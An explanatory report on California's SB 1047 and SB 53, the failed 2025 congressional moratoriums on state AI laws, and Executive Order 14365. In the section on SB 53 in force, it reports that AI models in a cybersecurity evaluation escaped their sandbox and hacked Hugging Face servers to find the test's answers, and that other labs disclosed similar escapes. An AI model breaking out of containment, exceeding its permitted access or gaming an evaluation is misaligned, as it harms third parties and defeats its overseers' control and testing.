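Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, supported it. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

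Much of the opposition came from the technology industry. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, predicted in a letter to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would hurt start-ups and discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. After the veto, the president of the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub "at tremendous risk", according to CalChamber.

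Eight members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, an unusual step for federal lawmakers. Mission Local reports that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Some technology executives dismissed those concerns as "science fiction".

Moving its headquarters to another state would not have exempted a company from SB 1047, so the prediction that engineers and companies would leave had the same weakness as the later warnings about New York. Opponents had a better argument about uncertainty, because a developer could not have known in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. The developer's duty of care would also have covered some copies modified by others, making it riskier to publish the weights that some start-ups rely on. The bill never took effect, so it is unknown how much this would have discouraged releases.

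### What the veto message argued

Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argues that "smaller, specialized models" could become at least as dangerous as the models the bill covered, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objects that it ignored how people use a system, including whether it makes critical decisions, handles sensitive data or operates in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

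The first objection has some force, because the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million, even after the state updated the computing threshold. The second is weaker, because SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and similar disasters, and a general-purpose model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous however other customers use it. Rules based on use suit a hiring tool better than they suit a general-purpose model.

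Newsom raised economic concerns only briefly in his veto message. He opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and later warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. He did not predict that companies would leave or estimate lost jobs or investment. He also rejected two arguments that opponents of state regulation often use, writing that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

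The law Newsom signed a year later makes his stated reason for the veto look incomplete. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how people use them, so it doesn't cover small, specialized models. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need another law. The two bills differ most in how much they require of developers, which was the industry's complaint. This suggests, but does not prove, that economic pressure mattered more than the veto message indicates. Newsom had also asked for rules based on better evidence, and he commissioned a study to provide it.

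### From the expert report to SB 53

The study's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. Their final report came out in June 2025 and strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to include requirements based on the report's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

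The report's approach was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that Cuéllar helped write, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Developers, who have most of the technical knowledge, choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks their claims.

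GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law as enacted. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

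SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer doesn't comply with the framework it has published. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks that promise little, because those are harder to violate.

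Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

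Legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

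### What the second law dropped

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Protocol that meets a standard of reasonable care | Framework with content the developer chooses |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published report |
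| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but developers must describe their use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Internal use | Same assessment as for release, except for training and evaluation | Regular risk summaries to the state |
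| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Computing clusters | Operators must identify large customers | No requirement |
| Main penalty | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New oversight body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

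Most of the requirements that SB 53 dropped could have stopped a release or cost a developer a large sum. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost $10 million for the cheapest covered model and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

Without mandatory audits, the state also has few ways to verify developers' claims under a "trust but verify" approach. It depends on the developers' own reports and on employees who come forward. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new provisions do not cover an engineer who discovers a danger but is not responsible for safety risks, although California's general whistleblower law still protects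 employees who report violations.

### SB 53 in force

The major developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 made them compulsory. But at a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reports.

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Developers can file reports confidentially through the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

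The law's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting their test environment to the internet, escaped, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the evaluation's answers. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

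An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this because the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the attack may have met parts of this definition but doubts that it met all of them. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta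 soon disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he has a good case based on the bill's text. The bill counted an event as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and involved either a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of a developer's controls. It made no exception for tests. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers did not increase the risk of critical harm.

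A duty to report would not necessarily have prevented the attack. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would not have helped either, because it did not apply to models still in training or evaluation. The bill's requirements for security before training and for yearly audits would have been more likely to expose the weak test environment. As it was, outside researchers from the nonprofit METR and from Redwood Research could investigate only on terms agreed with OpenAI, which excluded how well the company had responded.

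On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The case shows that a developer can face a serious lawsuit in California even without a strict AI statute. But older, more general laws may leave companies less certain of their obligations than a specific safety standard would.

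### Has California's AI industry suffered?

There is little sign so far that SB 53 has hurt the industry, but the evidence is thin. The figures Newsom cited when he signed it describe the period before it took effect. In 2024, 15.7 percent of American AI job postings were in California, and Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A fall in those shares after 2025 would be a reason to investigate the law's effect, but it could have other causes.

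OpenAI's behavior is more informative. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, two years after it had warned that SB 1047 would drive talent away. The request suggests that the existing law was not doing it serious economic damage, though OpenAI may also have wanted to repair its reputation after the attack or to see its rivals bound by the same rules. The industry's experience under SB 53 cannot show whether SB 1047 would have done the harm its opponents predicted, because SB 53 omits the provisions they feared most.

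In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. He also told them to speed up work on two new auditing laws. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors that starts in 2029.

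The agencies' recommendations came out in November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown power goes further than SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down but gave the state no separate power to order this in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

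These are proposals, and most new California laws take effect only in the January after they pass. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead. If Congress does so and preempts state law, the federal law will override SB 53, as SB 53's text provides.

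## Congress in 2025: two failed attempts to block state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws by attaching a ban on them to bills the leaders were determined to pass, first a budget bill and then the annual defense bill. The House approved a ten-year moratorium in May, four months before California enacted SB 53. The Senate removed it from the budget bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and the second attempt failed in December without a vote.

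### A ten-year ban in the House budget bill

On May 11, 2025, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of the budget bill. One section would have funded AI for federal computer systems and barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The committee approved the text three days later, after an amendment to remove the moratorium failed (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). Guthrie credited Representative Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the Great American AI Act, with a major part in drafting the moratorium.

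Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed the idea as a "learning period" in May 2024, when he counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals. His version would also have limited burdensome new federal rules. He cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used the same precedent at a hearing the week before the House committee's vote. He argued that the tax moratorium had kept state laws from stifling online commerce, and he credited it and other decisions of the period with five straight years of record productivity gains and investment growth by 2000. The moratorium is weak evidence for a ban on nearly all state rules written for AI. A five-year run that ended in 2000 must have begun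 well before the moratorium, which Congress passed in 1998. The act also restricted taxes, not safety or consumer protection rules, and Congress first passed it for three years rather than the ten that Cruz mentioned.

Cruz ended the hearing by asking four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period or some other form of federal preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI was unsure what a learning period meant, but said one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded "great". The executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave agreed.

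Republicans planned to pass the budget bill through reconciliation, so they needed to connect the moratorium to federal money. Inside Global Tech (2025) reports that Obernolte argued the moratorium would "safeguard" the $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department for AI. This procedural defense seems to have relied on the economic argument that a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and leave the government with worse products to buy.

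Obernolte told the committee that Congress "needs to get its act together" and pass a national framework for regulating AI, and that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied that her state had passed laws against harms for which there were no clear federal protections. But another Democrat, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI Act a year earlier, supported a moratorium of two to four years.

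On May 16, a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject the proposal. Obernolte called their claims unfounded and said that states could still enforce traditional consumer protection laws, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). House Republicans then exempted state laws with criminal penalties. The committee's spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this change was important for laws against child sexual abuse material. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium before the final vote, but the House Rules Committee defeated the attempt. The House passed the whole budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present.

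### Broadband money and the Byrd rule

Cruz's committee tied the moratorium to federal spending to get it past the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech. The committee's June 5 version made a pause in state AI regulation a condition of funding from BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program, and added $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure.

Senators then argued over how much money a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) described the condition as applying to the new $500 million. But Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out that the bill also let the Commerce Department take back grants it had already committed to a state if that state did not comply. Some states had already begun to spend that money.

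The parliamentarian cleared the provision over the weekend of June 21 but reopened her review a few days later. Cruz issued a revised text on June 25. His committee insisted that the pause was voluntary and would bind only states that chose to take a share of the $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced the parliamentarian's decision that the pause could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the new money, Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports.

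Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought states could still lose the older money. She argued that the commerce secretary, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could withhold approval unless the state accepted the new funds and the attached pause. Broadband Breakfast reports that Cruz's office disputed this. The final version of his text did not settle the matter, because it let the department take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that had accepted any of the new money and then broken the conditions, without specifying that this meant only the new money.

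The strength of the ban depended on whether Cruz or Cantwell was right. If Cruz was right, the states with the most ambitious AI laws could have kept them at little cost, since $500 million divided equally among 50 states is $10 million each, which California could easily refuse. If Cantwell was right, the provision would have put far more pressure on states, but it would also have violated the parliamentarian's condition and threatened broadband projects in many Republican states.

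### The Cruz and Blackburn compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium partly because of her state's music industry. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect songwriters and performers from unauthorized AI imitations of their voices and images. On June 29 she announced an agreement with Cruz. It shortened the pause to five years and let states regulate matters such as children's online safety and artists' voices, as long as their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025).

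The full text of the pause, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), exempted state laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. It also exempted "generally applicable" laws, and its examples included laws on deceptive business practices, child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. A law that imposed design, documentation or liability requirements specifically on AI models would not have been exempt, so the pause would have covered a frontier safety law like SB 53 in any state that took the money.

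In *The AI Moratorium*, published on the night of the announcement, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the research group LawAI, argue that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. They argue that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and what they produce, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by definition. The burden test might have applied only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law, but a comma before the test suggested that it applied to every item. They add that applying the test to common law alone would make little sense, because common law is general and unlikely to single out AI.

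They also expected that private companies could sue a state that tried to enforce an AI law covered by the pause. Even if the courts eventually sided with Tennessee, the state might have to defend the ELVIS Act case by case.

The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* reads the amendment differently, as simply adding examples to an existing exemption for generally applicable laws. But many of the laws at issue were not general. A coalition of more than 130 organizations told senators that states had passed them to deal with new problems caused by algorithms and AI, so "they burden AI systems by design". *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a page of statements collected by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes the coalition's letter. The coalition had the better reading of the text, because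 an exemption for children's online safety does little if it excludes laws written to protect children from AI.

Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, complained that the senators had written the new language without its input. The West Coast dockworkers' union objected that the language would prevent states from protecting workers from automation, and a road safety group worried about its effect on state rules for self-driving cars. The Writers Guild of America East urged people to call their senators.

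Blackburn abandoned the agreement on June 30, a day after announcing it. She told the Senate that there were "problems with the language" and that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that protected governors, state legislators and attorneys general. She also mentioned concerns among House members. In a written statement, she argued more generally that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own preemptive laws, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a national framework for online privacy (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025)).

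### The 99-1 vote

Cruz withdrew the compromise during the Senate's all-night session on the budget bill. He told his colleagues that it would have passed easily and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed outside interests for its collapse and claimed, without offering evidence, that "Communist China" had hated the deal. He also listed California's Governor Gavin Newsom, the mayor of Los Angeles, the head of a teachers' union and "radical leftwing groups" among the deal's opponents.

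Blackburn then called up an amendment, written with Cantwell, to remove the whole provision. Cruz suggested adopting it by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it. He had withdrawn the compromise, so the text the Senate struck was the earlier ten-year version.

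The result exaggerates how unpopular the ban was among Republicans. By the time of the vote, its sponsor had given up, and there was nothing to gain by defending it. A few days earlier, Axios had pointed out that four Republicans could defeat the ban if every Democrat joined them. The roll call does not show whether that many would have voted against it while it still had a chance.

Axios (2025) reports that the Republican opponents thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to broadband grants. The Senate passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. Losing even one senator over the moratorium could have endangered Trump's tax cuts, so party leaders could not easily ignore the opponents. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

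### Who fought over the ban

Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's account on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee, also describes an event she and Blackburn held with the attorneys general of Washington State and Tennessee. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, called the states a check on what may be "the most powerful corporations in human history". More than 260 state legislators objected too. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, turned against the ban after the House had passed it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the collapse of Republican support to this opposition and that of the governors.

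These groups had little in common apart from their opposition to the ban. Governors wanted to keep their authority, parents' groups wanted to keep laws on chatbots and social media, and musicians wanted to keep control of their voices. The ban was broad enough to threaten all of these. If it had covered only rules for frontier developers, most of the groups would have had no law to defend.

The moratorium had fewer supporters than opponents, but they were powerful. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), it was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it. The companies' support complicates the charge of regulatory capture, because Microsoft and Meta would have had a reason to keep state AI laws if those laws mainly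 protected large companies from smaller rivals. Large companies might still prefer a federal law they had helped write, but a moratorium without a federal standard would have removed rules for companies of every size.

### Growth and China in the debate

Supporters in Congress usually presented the moratorium as a way to protect start-ups and stay ahead of China. On May 21, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. Its chairman, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, warned that "heavy-handed regulations" could prevent "the next great American company" from succeeding and let China take the lead in AI, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity*. Thierer testified that a pause would give the AI market time to grow and let innovators invest and compete against China.

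Industry groups repeated both claims in June. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote on June 9 that a patchwork of state rules would "hit hardest on small businesses", CFO Dive reports. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and network companies, praised Cruz's text as essential to "winning America's AI race with China". In his summary of the bill, Cruz said state regulation was "strangling AI deployment" and compared it to European rules (FOX 26 Houston's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes withholding broadband funding from states that regulate AI*).

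The argument fit few of the laws senators were debating. Rules on robocalls, deepfakes and singers' voices have little effect on whether an American or a Chinese company builds the best model. A rule on training or releasing frontier models might have more, but the public fight over the moratorium was mostly about children, consumers and artists. The claim about small businesses was stronger, but Congress could have exempted small firms from state laws instead of proposing a moratorium that also shielded Microsoft.

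Opponents seldom disputed the economic argument. Representative Lori Trahan, Obernolte's later co-author, argued at the May hearing that the committee's Republican leaders had repeatedly blocked federal action. *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan* (Trahan, 2025) lists privacy legislation, whistleblower protections and a transparency bill among the blocked measures. She therefore had little reason to expect Congress to fill the gap left by suspended state laws.

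Thierer denied that there would be such a gap, arguing that the common law and existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products cover AI. These general laws can punish a company that deceives or injures someone, and the moratorium would have left most of them in force. But they usually apply only after harm has occurred, and they may not fit a new kind of harm. They also do not require a developer to publish its safety plans or report a dangerous incident that injured nobody. Thierer's argument is stronger for a discriminatory hiring tool, which civil rights law already covers, than for a frontier model that might contribute to a disaster.

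### The defense bill

In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers from federal regulations that held back their products. Applicants would have to describe their products' risks and how they planned to reduce them. Each waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it for up to ten years in total. Like the moratorium, the bill relied on the economic argument that developers need room to experiment before the government writes lasting rules. It would not have overridden state laws, and Congress did not pass it in 2025.

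The campaign against state laws resumed in November. On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, disclosed that House leaders wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that Scalise and Sacks led the effort, which aimed to stop emerging regulation in New York and California (*Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, 2025). Rules for frontier developers had become a main target, including California's SB 53, which had already been enacted, and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor was considering.

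Trump endorsed the plan on social media the next evening. He wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened this "Major Growth 'Engine'". He called for a single federal standard, either in the defense bill or in a separate bill, and warned that without it "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He also accused some states of trying to produce "Woke AI".

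His claim about growth was exaggerated, since the Federal Reserve economists later estimated that AI's contribution that quarter was small after subtracting imports. Even a much larger contribution would not have shown that state laws were slowing AI down. His warning about China assumed long delays, which SB 53 does not require.

The second attempt faced a harder vote than the first because the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the AI measure a "poison pill". Several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed it, according to Neenan (2025). Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told StateScoop that the proposal had nothing to do with defense. He added that neither the Senate majority leader nor the speaker of the House had prominently campaigned for it.

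The coalition from the summer reassembled quickly. *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an alliance of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. On the other side, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, major AI developers supported a federal standard and Sacks made a late push to get preemption into the bill.

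On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, though Republicans were "still looking at other places". Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called the measure's exclusion the technology companies' second defeat of the year. The bill's final text came out a few days later without preemption, and MeriTalk attributes the omission to strong resistance from both parties. Trump, who had been considering an executive order against state AI laws, signed it later in December.

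### Did Congress reject the economic argument?

Congress objected mainly to banning state AI laws without federal protections in place. Blackburn is the clearest example. She was willing to accept a five-year pause if it spared the laws she cared about, so she did not oppose every limit on state AI regulation. She changed her mind when the exemptions looked unreliable, and argued that federal protections should come first. Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium throughout, said after the vote that Congress could now work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers". Neither senator argued that growth or competition with China was unimportant.

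Many supporters and opponents of the ban wanted a national framework but disagreed about whether to suspend state laws before or after Congress had written it. Obernolte hoped that a pause would give Congress time to act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember, predicted that it would create a decade without rules, because Congress had already failed to regulate social media and privacy. Pressure from companies facing conflicting state laws has helped produce national standards before, which gives her argument some support. Companies that had won a ten-year pause would have had much less reason to accept a federal law.

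The ban faced other obstacles besides the lack of a federal standard. Some Republicans feared that their states could lose broadband money, and some governors might resist federal preemption even if it came with a strong standard. The Center for American Progress blames the summer defeat on serious drafting flaws and on the effort to make the ban fit the reconciliation rules. Better drafting might have kept Blackburn's support, and Cruz believed the deal would then have passed. The 99 votes are therefore weaker evidence of what most senators thought of the economic argument than they appear to be.

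Members of Congress never had to choose in 2025 between state laws and a specific set of national safety rules. Trump's call for a federal standard in November could have better tested their willingness to make that trade, but Republican leaders were reportedly seeking another enforcement ban and had not released a text when he endorsed the plan. The economic argument persuaded Republican leaders and the White House, but it did not persuade other Republicans to give up laws their own states had passed. Analyzing the summer defeat, the Carnegie Endowment concluded that supporters would need either another reconciliation bill or a compromise with Democrats. It suggested that a compromise might combine AI research funding with action on cybersecurity, children's safety and the government's own use of AI, but thought one unlikely in the political climate of 2025.

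## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on using the defense bill to preempt state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He presented it as a way to check the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws until Congress passed a national standard. An executive order cannot void a state law, so its effect depended on what federal agencies could do with their existing powers.

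The text in the Federal Register (2025) contains six main instructions. The table gives the deadline for each and the latest known outcome.

| Instruction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed, and still unpublished on April 24 |
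| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states with listed laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed, and still pending on September 30 |
| FCC: consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Not yet due on April 24 |
| FTC: explain when federal law overrides state laws on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, and still a proposal in late November |
| White House advisers: recommend legislation to Congress | None | Published March 20, 2026 |

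### Growth and the AI race as justification

Trump opens the order with the economic argument that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that its companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. The order does not name China, although Trump had named it three weeks earlier when he endorsed the ban in the defense bill.

In the order, Trump complains that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes that is especially hard on start-ups, increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. The patchwork complaint is his main economic claim, but he gives no estimate of the cost. He also exaggerates the problem by asserting that state regulation creates 50 different regimes "by definition". Most state AI laws are narrow, and the main frontier safety laws overlap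 heavily.

The order also credits the administration's policies with "trillions of dollars of investments". If investment grew that much while dozens of states were passing AI laws, those laws cannot have been a severe obstacle, though investment might have been higher without them.

A court will not strike down a state law merely because it slows growth. Much of the administration's legal case has therefore relied on the complaint about ideological bias, particularly the claim that some laws force AI models to give false answers.

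### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force a day before the deadline (Lee, 2026, *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*). The attorney general chairs it, and its members include senior officials from the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The law firm Baker Botts takes their seniority as a sign that the department will treat these cases as important constitutional disputes (*Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*).

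The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy of maintaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A court cannot invalidate a state law just because it is inconsistent with a president's policy, so the order suggests that a law might unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or be "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. LawAI reads the last phrase as permission to use any other legal basis the department can come up with.

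The interstate commerce argument relies on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Courts can strike down even a law that does not favor local businesses if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Critics of state AI laws argue that developers offer the same model nationwide, so one strict state can in effect set the rules for all the others.

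The main reply is that the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rules even though they too affected farmers across the country. Frontier safety laws don't favor local firms either. Many leading AI companies are based in California, so much of the cost of SB 53 falls on the state's own businesses. State rules can also differ without conflicting, as California's and New York's reporting deadlines do.

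A challenger would probably have to compare a law's burdens with its benefits, so the evidence on compliance costs would matter. If a frontier safety law takes each developer about one employee's time, as AEI estimated for New York's RAISE Act, the burden on commerce is small. The benefit is uncertain, but courts rarely require legislatures to prove it precisely. A broad law on the use of AI in hiring or lending would be easier to challenge because it imposes costs on many more businesses.

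The argument that existing federal regulations preempt state laws has a different weakness. It requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state law, and the administration has been removing federal AI rules. The rules it removed include Biden's reporting requirements for frontier developers, which overlapped with SB 53 more than most federal rules do.

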